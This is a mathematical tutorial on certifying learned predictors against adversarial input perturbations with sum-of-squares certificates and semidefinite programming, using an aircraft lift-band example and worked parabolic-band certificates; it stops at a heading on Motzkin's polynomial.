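# Checking learned predictors over adversarial input regions with sum-of-squares certificates

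## What is being checked: predictors, adversarial regions and containment

A learned predictor is a function, fitted to data, that takes measurements as input and returns a number, an interval or a class label. Tests on held-out data measure how often the predictor is right, but they give little information about its behaviour near any one point. It can be right at a point and wrong a short distance away, where a noisy sensor or a deliberate attacker may well move the input. Verification specifies a set of altered versions of a data point and tries to prove that the predictor is right on all of them. If the predictor is a polynomial, or can be described by polynomial equations and inequalities, the proof can be an algebraic identity built from sums of squared polynomials. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, can search for that identity.

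### A band around the lift of an aircraft

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) includes a regression problem from aeronautics, in which the lift coefficient y is predicted from an input u with two entries, the angle of attack and the sideslip angle. The data come from 16 flights of a small remotely piloted aircraft, which NASA's Langley Research Center flew to study loss of control, the largest category of fatal accidents for commercial jets. In each flight, the angle of attack rose until the aircraft stalled and then recovered. The flights were nominally identical, but the measured lift varied considerably between them.

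Their model is a band predictor: for each input it returns an interval of outputs, from f(u) − γ to f(u) + γ, where f is a polynomial of degree four and γ is a fixed number. The graph of such a model is a band,

P = {(u, y) : |y − f(u)| ≤ γ},

and the predictor is correct at (u, y) when the pair lies in P. Trained on 1,350 points from 12 of the flights, the first band had γ = 0.127 and enclosed every training point.

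Separate studies of the data put a point's typical deviation between flights inside an ellipsoid with semi-axes of 0.2 in angle of attack, 0.5 + 0.5|ψ| in sideslip angle ψ and 0.02 in lift coefficient. This ellipsoid, centred on a data point, is the point's *adversarial region* A, the set of altered versions that an adversary or a disturbance may produce. Here the "adversary" is only the variation between flights. The ellipsoid covers changes in the output as well as the inputs, whereas in image recognition the region usually covers changes in the input alone.

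*Containment* means that A lies entirely inside P. This is a much stronger requirement than a correct prediction at the centre. The first band enclosed all 1,350 training points, but the ellipsoids around 108 of them extended outside it. A second band, fitted to 15 points on the surface of each ellipsoid, was 18% wider and reduced that count to at most 14. Campi and colleagues use such counts to bound the probability that the region around a new point will extend outside the band. The probability is between 4.8% and 12.0% for the first band and between 0.20% and 2.93% for the second. These bounds depend on accurate counts, and each count requires one containment check per data point.

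### Two margins, one question

A *margin* is a function that is non-negative exactly where the predictor is correct. For the band it is γ − |y − f(u)|. The absolute value is not a polynomial, so it helps to give each edge of the band its own margin:

m₁(u, y) = γ − y + f(u)  and  m₂(u, y) = γ + y − f(u).

Both are polynomials whenever f is, and containment holds when both are non-negative on all of A. (The single polynomial γ² − (y − f(u))² would do the same work, at twice the degree.)

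A classifier with K classes computes a score for each class and returns the label with the highest score. If c is the true class, the margin against a rival class i is the score difference

mᵢ(u) = f_c(u) − fᵢ(u),

so a check involves K − 1 margins, one for each rival. The region is most often an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε: every input in which no coordinate differs from the data point by more than ε. For an image, that means no pixel changes by more than ε. Readers who go to the literature should watch the sign. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, subtract the true class's score from the rival's, so that a proof of robustness there is an upper bound below zero. Conventions on ties differ too. A tie gives a margin of exactly zero, and anyone who counts ties as errors has to prove mᵢ ≥ δ for some small positive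 δ.

Write x for whatever the region perturbs, the pair (u, y) for the band and the input u for the classifier. Both checks then ask the same thing:

is m(x) ≥ 0 for every x in A?

This is equivalent to asking whether the worst-case margin m*, the smallest value of m on A, is non-negative. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) phrase the question for neural networks as whether the region lies in the set of safe inputs, or whether its image lies in the set of safe outputs. These formulations are equivalent to the one above and just as difficult to check, since m is generally not convex and may have many local minima on A.

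### Why testing can refute containment but not prove it

A single point x in A with m(x) < 0 proves that the predictor fails the check, and evaluating m at a point takes very little computation, but finding m(x) ≥ 0 at sampled points does not prove that the predictor passes. For example, take m(x) = (x − 0.35)² − 0.0001 on the interval from −1 to 1. This margin is negative only between 0.34 and 0.36, which is one hundredth of the interval. On a grid with spacing 0.1, the margin is positive at all 21 points, and equals 0.0024 at the nearest two, 0.3 and 0.4. A hundred random samples miss the negative region more than a third of the time. A finer grid would detect it, but with ten inputs, even 21 points per axis makes about 17 trillion points.

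Campi and colleagues recommend gridding when analytical methods fail, and they correctly call it an approximate check. Turning a grid into a proof also requires a bound on how fast m can change between neighbouring points.

An *attack* is a cleverer search. It starts somewhere in the region and moves the input to reduce the margin, stepping back whenever it leaves the region. This works at once in the example above, because the margin has a single valley. A neural network's margin has many, and the search can end in one where the network's answer is still right. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to give a wrong answer at one planted point near the edge of the region and right answers at every point that an attack found during training. They then ran projected gradient descent, the standard attack, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and a second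 suite of attacks. Across 26 networks, 206 planted counterexamples escaped every attack. In the two networks that they examined more closely, the wrong answers occupied thin slivers of the regions, which had radius 0.5 and 0.2, and the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classified correctly.

These networks were built to deceive, and ordinary training may not produce any as awkward, but defences that researchers judged by attacks alone have a poor record. Raghunathan and colleagues mention one that was broken within five days, and seven from a single 2018 conference that one team broke.

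### Certified, refuted, undecided

A verifier computes a number L that is provably no greater than m*. An attack samples the margin m and returns the lowest value it finds, U, which is never less than m*. If L ≥ 0, containment is *certified*. If U < 0, containment is *refuted*, and the point that gave U is the counterexample. If L < 0 ≤ U, the check is *undecided*. The predictor may be wrong somewhere in the region, or L may be too far below m*.

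A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim, and *complete* if it eventually decides every claim. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "undecided" is sound. Definitions of soundness vary slightly. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) applies soundness only to the answer "holds", and classes a solver that wrongly reports a violation as incomplete rather than unsound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. The difference matters for methods that enclose the network's possible outputs in a larger, simpler set. If that set extends past the safety limit, the true outputs may still be within the limit, so "undecided" is the only justified answer unless someone finds an input that actually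 violates it.

The yearly competition for neural-network verifiers awards 10 points for a correct proof or a correct refutation, gives none for an undecided instance, and deducts 150 for a wrong result, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

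A verifier based on a sound method can still accept false claims because of bugs in its code. When Zhou and colleagues ran established verifiers on their planted networks, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou each reported proofs of some claims that a known counterexample contradicted. The faults in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library, which assumed that the window in a pooling layer always moves by exactly its own width. The library's developers have since fixed this. A deployed network can also compute a different function from the one that was verified. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the difference between a full-precision network and its deployed version to construct deployments that provably mislead sound verifiers. A *certificate* is an identity that anyone can check without trusting the program that found it, so it guards against bugs in the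 search but not against a mismatch between the model and the deployed system.

### Positive semidefinite matrices and semidefinite programs

A symmetric matrix G is *positive semidefinite*, written G ⪰ 0, if vᵀGv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Let G have rows (1, t) and (t, 4). Then

vᵀGv = v₁² + 2t v₁v₂ + 4v₂² = (v₁ + t v₂)² + (4 − t²) v₂².

If t lies between −2 and 2, neither term on the right can be negative, so G ⪰ 0. If t = 3, the vector (−3, 1) gives 9 − 18 + 4 = −5, so G is not positive semidefinite. In general, a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c) is positive semidefinite exactly when a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and ac ≥ b².

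Finding the largest t for which G ⪰ 0 is a *semidefinite program* (SDP), and the answer is t = 2. An SDP optimises a linear function of the entries of an unknown matrix, subject to linear equations on those entries and the condition that the matrix be positive semidefinite. If the matrix is diagonal, this condition only requires each diagonal entry to be non-negative, and the problem reduces to a linear program. The average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite, because vᵀGv is linear in G. The feasible set is therefore convex, so every local optimum is global. Solvers find the optimum to within a small numerical error.

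The link with margins is visible in the example. Put v = (1, x), and the identity above becomes

1 + 2tx + 4x² = (1 + tx)² + (4 − t²)x²,

which proves, for t between −2 and 2, that a polynomial in x is never negative. A sum-of-squares certificate is a larger identity of this kind, with the adversarial region worked in.

### Two operations called lifting

*Feature lifting* is a training step that replaces the raw input u with a longer vector φ(u) of functions of u, such as its monomials, and fits a linear model to φ(u). Two inputs have 15 monomials of degree at most four, counting the constant, so a fourth-degree polynomial in two angles is a linear model in 15 features. Campi and colleagues note that training needs only the inner products between feature vectors, which a *kernel* function can compute without constructing φ(u). The choice of kernel affects verification. A polynomial kernel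 gives the band polynomial edges, but the Gaussian kernel, which Campi and colleagues use on a synthetic example, does not, so its edges need a polynomial approximation before sum-of-squares methods can handle them.

*Moment lifting* is used in verification. Take v = (1, x) again. The matrix vvᵀ has rows (1, x) and (x, x²). Replace x² with a new variable X, and any quadratic polynomial in x becomes a linear function of x and X. Requiring X = x² would bring back the original difficulty, so the SDP requires only that the matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, X) be positive semidefinite, which by the 2×2 rule means X ≥ x². Every pair (x, x²) satisfies this, but so do pairs with X > x². The minimum over this larger set can therefore be lower than the true minimum but never higher, so the bound is sound but may be loose.

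Raghunathan and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks, using a vector v that holds the constant 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs. The usual neuron computes z = max(x, 0), which is equivalent to the three polynomial conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0.

Feature lifting changes the predictor, while moment lifting does not change it but may weaken the bound. Both can be used with a polynomial band predictor, feature lifting before training and moment lifting when the trained predictor is checked.

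### Where the methods come from

Deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative everywhere is NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm for all cases is unlikely to exist. Sum-of-squares methods instead search only for proofs made of squares, up to a chosen degree. The University of Washington lecture notes *The sum-of-squares hierarchy and the proofs-to-algorithms paradigm* (2025) credit this idea to independent work by Naum Shor (1987), Pablo Parrilo and Yurii Nesterov (both 2000) and Jean Lasserre (2001). Jean-Louis Krivine (1964) and Gilbert Stengle (1974) had earlier proved the underlying theorems on when such proofs exist.

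Researchers turned to convex relaxations for neural networks around 2018 because they needed less computation than exact verifiers based on logic solvers, which could take hours over a single example on a network of about 100 hidden units. The first semidefinite relaxation from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang covered networks with one hidden layer. Their second, in 2018, covered any number of layers and certified a moderate-sized network for handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, where earlier certificates for networks trained in the same way had reached only about 0.05. A year later, Fazlyab and colleagues extended the approach to other kinds of neuron, which they described by quadratic inequalities. More recently, Campi and colleagues named sum-of-squares optimisation as a way to check containment for band predictors whose features are Bernstein polynomials, a standard basis for polynomials on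 an interval.

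## Why the check is easy for linear predictors and hard after feature lifting

The worst-case margin of a linear predictor over a ball has an exact formula with a short derivation. After feature lifting, the predictor is still linear in its features, but the formula no longer applies because the adversary can change the features only through the inputs. The features therefore change together, along a curved surface.

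### The worst case of a linear margin

Let m(x) = wᵀx + b be a linear margin, and let the adversarial region be the ball of radius r around a centre c. Every point of the ball is c + d for some d with ‖d‖ ≤ r, and

m(c + d) = wᵀc + b + wᵀd,

so the adversary controls only the last term. The *dual norm* of w, written ‖w‖′, is the largest value of wᵀd over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ 1. Since the ball is symmetric, the smallest value is −‖w‖′, and a ball of radius r scales it by r. The worst-case margin is therefore

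m* = wᵀc + b − r‖w‖′.

The dual norm depends on the shape of the ball. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the worst d points opposite to w. In an ℓ∞ ball, the adversary can move every coordinate by r in the harmful direction, so ‖w‖′ is the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ₁ ball limits the total change, so the worst attack changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and ‖w‖′ is that absolute weight. Dividing each coordinate by its semi-axis turns an ellipsoid into a Euclidean ball, so the same formula applies.

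In the ℓ∞ case, the effects of small changes to each pixel add up. If the 784 weights of a score difference have an average absolute value of 0.05, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 can lower the margin by as much as 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92.

For a band with centre line f(u) = aᵀu + a₀, the two margins have weight vectors (a, −1) and (−a, 1), which have the same dual norm. A ball around (c_u, c_y) lies in the band exactly when

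|c_y − f(c_u)| + r‖(a, −1)‖′ ≤ γ.

The formula is also useful in training. Adversarial training is a min-max problem because it minimises a worst-case loss, but *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) explains that for linear regression it reduces to an ordinary quadratic problem.

### Nearest boundary points and the critical radius

The same check can start from the distance to the nearest error. For a centre c inside the band, Campi and colleagues solve two programs:

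minimise ‖(u, y) − c‖ subject to y − f(u) ≥ γ,

minimise ‖(u, y) − c‖ subject to y − f(u) ≤ −γ.

The solutions are the points on the upper and lower edges nearest to c. The smaller of the two distances is the *critical radius* r*, the radius of the largest ball around c that the band contains. A ball of radius r passes the check exactly when c is in the band and r ≤ r*.

When f is linear, each program minimises a convex function under one linear inequality, so any local minimum is global. Setting the worst-case margin to zero gives the answer directly:

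r* = (γ − |c_y − f(c_u)|) / ‖(a, −1)‖′.

If the band is |y − 0.75u| ≤ 1 and the region is a disc centred at the origin, r* is the reciprocal of the Euclidean length of (0.75, −1). That length is 1.25, so r* = 0.8, and the nearest boundary points (u, y) are (−0.48, 0.64) and (0.48, −0.64). For other shapes, the dual norm replaces the Euclidean length. It is 1.75 for a square, which gives r* ≈ 0.571, and 1 for a diamond, which gives r* = 1.

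A critical radius settles the check for every radius at once. Campi and colleagues use this by scaling all their regions by a factor λ and plotting the bound on the risk against λ. The plot shows how strong a disturbance the predictor tolerates before the risk passes a chosen limit.

### A band with parabolic edges

An example with a lifted feature is the band |y − u²| ≤ 1 and a disc centred at the origin. The predictor is linear in the feature v = u², but the band's edges in the (u, y) plane are parabolas.

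The points above the band satisfy y > u² + 1. They form a convex set, the region inside a parabola, and the boundary point nearest the origin is (0, 1), at distance 1. The points below the band satisfy y < u² − 1. This set is not convex, because it includes (−1, −0.1) and (1, −0.1) but not their midpoint, (0, −0.1). The second program is therefore non-convex, even though the model is linear in its feature.

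In this example the program is small enough to solve by hand. On the lower edge y = u² − 1, the squared distance from the origin is

u² + (u² − 1)² = u⁴ − u² + 1.

Its derivative, 2u(2u² − 1), is zero at u = 0 and at u = ±1/√2. The nearest boundary points are (±0.707, −0.5), where the squared distance is 3/4, so the critical radius is √3/2 ≈ 0.866. The other stationary point, (0, −1), is at distance 1 and is a local maximum of the distance along the boundary.

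A gradient-based solver that starts directly below the centre can easily return (0, −1), because by symmetry the gradient there has no sideways component and the search stays on the line u = 0. The answer looks plausible because the upper edge is also at distance 1. The distance to any boundary point is an upper bound on the critical radius r*, so a solver that misses the nearest boundary point and stops at a more distant one overstates r*. Someone who relies on that value may then accept a region that extends outside the band.

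Spot checks can also miss failures here. At radius 0.9, the obvious test points are the centre and the top, bottom, left and right of the disc. The distance |y − u²| is 0 at the centre, 0.9 at the top and bottom, and 0.81 at the left and right, so all five points pass. But the point (0.73, −0.52) is inside the disc, at distance 0.896 from the origin, and outside the band, since |−0.52 − 0.533| = 1.053. Only about 1% of the disc lies outside the band.

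Campi and colleagues found the same effect in a synthetic example with 500 data points, each surrounded by a disc. They trained a band with a Gaussian kernel to enclose these five points of every disc. The band enclosed all 2,500 points, but 7 of the discs still extended outside it. They then moved the four outer points of each disc 50% farther from its centre and retrained. The new band was 8% wider and contained every disc, though only a containment check could establish that.

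The dual-norm formula fails because the region is not a ball in feature space. As u runs from −0.9 to 0.9, the feature vector (u, u²) traces an arc of a parabola. The point (0, 0.81) lies on the straight line between the two ends of the arc, but no input has those features. A ball that covers the arc also covers many other points that match no input.

The margin is linear in the features, and the minimum of a linear function over a curved set equals its minimum over the set's convex hull. If the hull has a short description, the check becomes a convex problem. For one input u with features u and u², the hull is the set where v ≥ u² and v ≤ 0.81, with v as the coordinate for u². With many inputs and all their monomials, we can't expect a short exact description in general, because some of these checks are NP-hard. Moment lifting replaces the hull with a larger set that semidefinite programming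 can optimize over.

### Lifted checks that stay easy

A polynomial margin in one variable on an interval is easy at any degree. Its minimum is at an endpoint or at a root of the derivative, and numerical methods find all such roots. The sum-of-squares view gives the same conclusion. David Hilbert proved in 1888 that every non-negative polynomial in one variable is a sum of squares, and that the same holds for every non-negative quadratic in any number of variables, as Ahmadi, Dibek and Hall (2021), in *Sums of Separable and Quadratic Polynomials*, recount. To apply this to an interval from a to b, substitute

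u = (a + bt²)/(1 + t²).

As t runs over the real line, u takes every value in the interval except b, where non-negativity follows by continuity. Multiplying the margin by a high enough power of 1 + t² clears the denominators without changing its sign. The result is a polynomial in t that is non-negative everywhere exactly when the margin is non-negative on the interval.

This covers band predictors with one input when the region is a rectangle or a disc. For a rectangle, the worst output is always at the top or bottom, which leaves a polynomial in u alone. For a disc, the squared distance to an edge is a polynomial in u, as in the parabola example. A model that adds separate functions of each input, with no products between inputs, is also easy to check over a box, because each term can be minimised separately.

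Quadratic margins are easy in any number of variables when the region is a single ball or ellipsoid, whether or not they are convex. This follows from the *S-lemma*, which Xia (2014), in *S-Lemma with Equality and Its Applications*, traces to work by Yakubovich in 1971. Let m be a quadratic margin and write the ball as g(x) ≥ 0, with g(x) = r² − ‖x − c‖². If r > 0, these two statements are equivalent:

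- m(x) ≥ 0 for every x with g(x) ≥ 0;
- there is a number λ ≥ 0 such that m(x) − λg(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

The second statement implies the first because m(x) ≥ λg(x) ≥ 0 inside the ball. The converse is surprising, since m may be saddle-shaped. Its proof relies on a theorem of Dines, according to *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013). Dines showed that the pairs of values that two quadratic forms take at the same point make up a convex set, even when neither form is convex. A line can then separate these pairs from the forbidden combinations of signs, and its slope gives λ.

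The practical gain is that the second statement has no region left in it. Shift the centre to the origin and write m(x) = xᵀQx + 2pᵀx + s. Then the condition on λ is that the matrix with rows

(Q + λI, p) and (pᵀ, s − λr²)

be positive semidefinite. This is a semidefinite program with a single unknown number, and it has no relaxation gap. The parabola example belongs here, since 1 + y − u² is quadratic in (u, y) and the region is a disc; the next section writes out its certificate.

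The equivalence can fail with two or more quadratic constraints. The same construction, now with one multiplier per constraint, is called the *S-procedure*. It still proves containment when it succeeds, but it can fail even when the claim is true. This matters because many regions are a ball cut down to the valid inputs, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, and each of those limits is another constraint. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the hidden convexity still holds when linear inequalities are added to a ball.

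### Checks that are NP-hard

Replacing the ball with a box makes the quadratic case NP-hard, because it then contains the *maximum cut* problem: divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each node i a variable xᵢ between −1 and 1, and consider the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all edges. With the other variables fixed, this sum is linear in any one of them, so moving that variable to −1 or to 1 does not increase the sum. Repeating the step for each variable leads to a corner of the box. At a corner, an edge contributes −1 if its ends are in different groups and +1 otherwise, so for a graph with E edges,

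minimum of the sum = E − 2 × (size of the maximum cut).

For a graph with E edges, the margin m(x) = Σ xᵢxⱼ + 2K − E, where the sum runs over the edges ij, is non-negative on the box [−1, 1]ⁿ exactly when no cut has more than K edges. For a triangle, E = 3 and the maximum cut has 2 edges, so the minimum of the sum over the box is −1. Over a Euclidean ball of radius r, the same sum is easy to minimise because its minimum is r²/2 times the smallest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, which gives −r²/2 for the triangle. A quadratic predictor can therefore be easy to verify against Euclidean perturbations but intractable to verify against the ℓ∞ perturbations that are standard for images.

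Finding an approximate minimum can also be hard. Maximum cut is hard to approximate beyond a certain accuracy, and *On the complexity of nonlinear mixed-integer optimization* (2010) notes that this carries over to quadratic forms on the cube.

Checking whether a degree-four polynomial is non-negative is NP-hard even when the input region is a ball. The standard proof starts from *copositivity*, which asks whether xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every vector x with no negative entries. Murty and Kabadi proved that deciding this is NP-hard, as *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems* (2010) recounts. Substituting xᵢ = zᵢ² removes the sign condition and gives the quartic Σ Qᵢⱼzᵢ²zⱼ², which is non-negative everywhere exactly when Q is copositive. Every term has degree four, so scaling z by a nonzero t multiplies the value by t⁴ and preserves its sign. The quartic is therefore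 non-negative on a ball around the origin exactly when it is non-negative everywhere, so checking it over the ball is just as hard.

Murty and Kabadi's proof used the subset-sum problem, which is hard only when the numbers involved are very large. Later reductions from the stable-set problem removed that limitation, according to *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013). Ahmadi and colleagues proved that non-negativity is NP-hard to decide even for quartics in which variables interact only through quadratic terms and each higher-degree term involves a single variable. Either the quadratic interactions or the separate fourth powers would be easy to handle alone.

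Linear predictors are easy to check partly because their correct set is given as a list of inequalities, each of which needs one use of the dual-norm formula. Some predictors are instead given as the convex hull of a set of training points, a case that Campi and colleagues say their theory covers. The hull can also be described by inequalities, one for each flat face, but there may be exponentially many. Freund and Orlin showed in 1985 that deciding whether a cube lies inside the hull of a given list of points is co-NP-complete. Kellner and Theobald (2014) start from this result in *Sum of Squares Certificates for Containment of H-polytopes in V-polytopes*.

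These results also imply that if every true containment claim had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal co-NP. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal, so some true claims probably need very long certificates, whatever the proof method.

Some problems are tractable despite the hardness results. Khajavirad (2026) notes in *A polynomial-time solvable class of sparse box-constrained polynomial optimization problems* that polynomial-time algorithms exist at every degree when the number of variables is fixed. This covers the aircraft band, which has only three variables. Khajavirad also proves that quadratics over a box are tractable when few of the variables interact and the non-convexity is limited.

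### What a kernel changes

A kernel predictor f(u) = Σ αₖK(uₖ, u) + b is a weighted sum with one term per training point. Training only has to find the weights αₖ, and f is linear in them, but verification depends on how f varies with u.

With the polynomial kernel K(u, u′) = (1 + uᵀu′)ᵈ, each term is a polynomial of degree d in u, and so is the sum, however many training points there are. For example, training points at 1 and −1 with weights of one half, degree d = 2 and offset b = −1 give

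½(1 + u)² + ½(1 − u)² − 1 = u²,

the centre line of the parabolic band. Expanding the kernel turns the predictor into an explicit polynomial, and everything above applies to it. Campi and colleagues report that polynomial edges are what allowed them to find the global minima of the two nearest-boundary programs for the aircraft data.

The Gaussian kernel K(u, u′) = exp(−‖u − u′‖²/σ²) does not expand to a polynomial of any degree. One way round this is to work in feature space after all. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary move the feature vector anywhere in a ball of radius δ, and there the dual-norm argument gives an exact worst-case error of |y − f(u)| + δ‖f‖, where ‖f‖ is the length of the predictor's weight vector in feature space. If the feature ball covers the image of the input region, this is a sound bound for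 the original problem. For the Gaussian kernel, an input change of length ρ moves the feature vector by

√(2 − 2exp(−ρ²/σ²)),

so δ has to be at least this large. (In the table of input radii that Ribeiro and colleagues give, the Gaussian entry appears to have δ where this calculation gives δ². For δ below 1, the printed version allows too large an input change.)

The bound takes very little computation, but it can be loose because the feature ball includes feature vectors that no input can produce. The parabolic band is a convenient test because the polynomial kernel with d = 2 gives ‖f‖ = 1. Suppose y stays at 0 and the input moves from 0 by at most ρ. The band tolerates this up to ρ = 1. The feature vector moves by up to √(2ρ² + ρ⁴), so the feature-space bound certifies the band only up to ρ = 0.644.

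A tighter method is to replace f with a polynomial p and prove a bound ε on the error, so that |f(u) − p(u)| ≤ ε throughout the region. Then

γ − y + f(u) ≥ (γ − ε) − y + p(u),

and the other margin works the same way. If the region lies in the band of half-width γ − ε around p, it lies in the original band. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, use this pattern for tanh, a smooth function that some neural networks apply at each neuron. They take ε from the remainder of a Taylor series or of an interpolating polynomial, split the domain into pieces to keep it small, and verify the resulting polynomial claims with sums of squares.

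The same approach works for a Gaussian kernel when the region is small compared with σ. In the synthetic example of Campi and colleagues, σ = 2 and the discs have radius at most 0.05. With s = (u − uₖ)²/σ², expanding exp(−s) to second order around the value of s at the disc's centre gives a fourth-degree polynomial in u. The Taylor remainder is below 0.00001 wherever the training point uₖ lies, so the total error ε is at most 0.00001 times the sum of the absolute weights |αₖ|. That sum needs checking, because a predictor with large weights that nearly cancel can have an ε comparable to γ. Each data point also needs its own polynomial, and a larger region or a narrower kernel needs a higher degree. A check may fail because of ε rather than the predictor, so any supposed counterexample has to be tested on f itself.

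Without such a proof, the critical radius of a kernel predictor is known only from attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for 388 FashionMNIST clothing images by attacking each image at different radii to narrow down the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded. For the median image, the attack needed a larger perturbation to succeed against a kernel classifier with ordinary training than against a fully connected neural network with adversarial training. These radii are upper bounds, like the distance of 1 in the parabola example, because a better attack might succeed at a smaller radius. The comparison may therefore partly reflect how well the attack works on each type of model.

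## Building a sum-of-squares certificate step by step

A certificate gives a lower bound on the critical radius, which attacks can only bound from above. It is an identity that writes the margin as a sum of terms that are each nonnegative on the adversarial region. We can search for one by solving a semidefinite program, without testing any points.

### The procedure

First describe the region A by polynomial inequalities gᵢ(x) ≥ 0. A Euclidean ball needs only one, r² − ‖x − c‖² ≥ 0, and so does an ellipsoid. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε needs one for each coordinate, ε² − (xᵢ − cᵢ)² ≥ 0. The aim is an identity of the form

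m(x) − t = σ₀(x) + σ₁(x)g₁(x) + σ₂(x)g₂(x) + …,

where t is a number and every σ is a sum of squares (SOS). To find one:

1. Choose a *relaxation order* k. No term in the identity may have degree above 2k, so 2k has to be at least the degree of the margin m and of every gᵢ.
2. Write each unknown σ in terms of an unknown positive semidefinite matrix, its Gram matrix.
3. Equate the coefficients of each monomial on the two sides. This gives linear equations in t and the matrix entries.
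4. Solve the SDP that maximises t subject to these equations.

At any point of A, every gᵢ and every σ is non-negative. The right-hand side is then a sum of non-negative numbers, so m ≥ t. If t ≥ 0, the identity certifies containment, and anyone can check the identity by multiplying out the right-hand side.

The multipliers σᵢ restrict the claim to the region A. Outside A, some gᵢ is negative, so the identity can hold even where m is below t. Without the multipliers, the identity would imply that the margin is at least t for every input, which is false for most useful predictors.

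If the problem also includes an equation h(x) = 0, the multiplier of h can be any polynomial, because the product is zero wherever the equation holds. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) uses such terms to encode neurons.

### The Gram matrix

Let z(x) be the vector of all monomials of degree at most k. A polynomial p of degree 2k is SOS exactly when

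p(x) = z(x)ᵀ G z(x)

for some positive semidefinite matrix G. Laurent and Slot (2024), in *An Overview of Convergence Rates for Sum of Squares Hierarchies*, derive this by collecting coefficients. If p = Σ qⱼ², each qⱼ has the form aⱼᵀz for a coefficient vector aⱼ, so G = Σ aⱼaⱼᵀ works, and it is positive semidefinite. In the other direction, let G have eigenvalues λⱼ ≥ 0 and unit eigenvectors vⱼ. Then p = Σ λⱼ(vⱼᵀz)², so the squares can be read off from the eigenvectors.

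A polynomial can have many Gram matrices because different products can give the same monomial. For example, u² is both u · u and 1 · u². The SDP solver searches among these matrices for one that is positive semidefinite.

The previous section's parabola gives a small case to solve by hand. The squared distance from the origin to the lower edge of the band was u⁴ − u² + 1. Take z = (1, u, u²) and look for the largest t such that u⁴ − u² + 1 − t is SOS. A symmetric 3×3 matrix has six entries, and matching the five coefficients leaves one of them free. Call it a. The Gram matrix has rows

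(1 − t, 0, a), (0, −1 − 2a, 0) and (a, 0, 1).

It is positive semidefinite when a ≤ −1/2 and 1 − t ≥ a². The largest t comes from a = −1/2, which gives t = 3/4 and the identity

u⁴ − u² + 1 = 3/4 + (u² − 1/2)².

This is the squared critical radius we found earlier with calculus. The SDP is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at the stationary point u = 0.

### Certifying the parabolic band

The same bound follows from the general procedure, which needs no formula for the distance. The band is |y − u²| ≤ 1, and the region is the disc g(u, y) = 3/4 − u² − y² ≥ 0. For the lower edge, the margin is 1 + y − u². At order one, σ₁ has to be a constant λ ≥ 0, and

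σ₀ = 1 + y − u² − t − λg = (1 − t − 3λ/4) + y + (λ − 1)u² + λy².

With z = (1, u, y), its Gram matrix has rows

(1 − t − 3λ/4, 0, 1/2), (0, λ − 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, λ).

This matrix is positive semidefinite when λ ≥ 1 and (1 − t − 3λ/4)λ ≥ 1/4. The best t for a given λ is therefore 1 − 3λ/4 − 1/(4λ), which decreases as λ grows beyond 1. The optimum is λ = 1 and t = 0, and the certificate is

1 + y − u² = (3/4 − u² − y²) + (y + 1/2)².

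We can check this by expanding the square into y² + y + 1/4. The y² terms cancel, and the constants add up to 1. Both terms on the right are zero at (±0.707, −0.5), the nearest boundary points from the previous section.

The certificate fails as soon as the disc grows. Let the squared radius be 3/4 + δ for some δ > 0. Replacing 3/4 by 3/4 + δ in the identity leaves a remainder of −δ:

1 + y − u² = (3/4 + δ − u² − y²) + (y + 1/2)² − δ.

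No other choice of squares can remove it, because the point with u² = 1/2 + δ and y = −1/2 lies on the edge of the larger disc and has margin −δ. A certificate of any order with t ≥ 0 would prove that this margin is non-negative, so none exists. The identity for the original disc is therefore as strong as possible.

For the upper edge, the margin is 1 − y + u². The same calculation gives t = 1 − 3λ/4 − 1/(4λ) again, but now the u² entry of the Gram matrix is 1 + λ, so λ no longer has to be at least 1. The best value is λ = 1/√3, which gives t = 1 − √3/2 ≈ 0.134, the true worst-case margin. The nearby value λ = 2/3 avoids the square roots and gives t = 1/8:

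1 − y + u² = (2/3)(3/4 − u² − y²) + (2/3)(y − 3/4)² + (5/3)u² + 1/8.

On the right, the first term expands to 1/2 − (2/3)u² − (2/3)y², and the second to (2/3)y² − y + 3/8. The y² terms cancel, the u² terms add up to u², and the constants are 1/2 + 3/8 + 1/8 = 1.

Together, the two identities prove that the band contains the disc of radius √3/2 ≈ 0.866. The proof for the upper edge has enough slack for a rounded multiplier, but the proof for the lower edge works only if λ is exactly 1, which a numerical solver rarely returns.

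### Motzkin's polynomial

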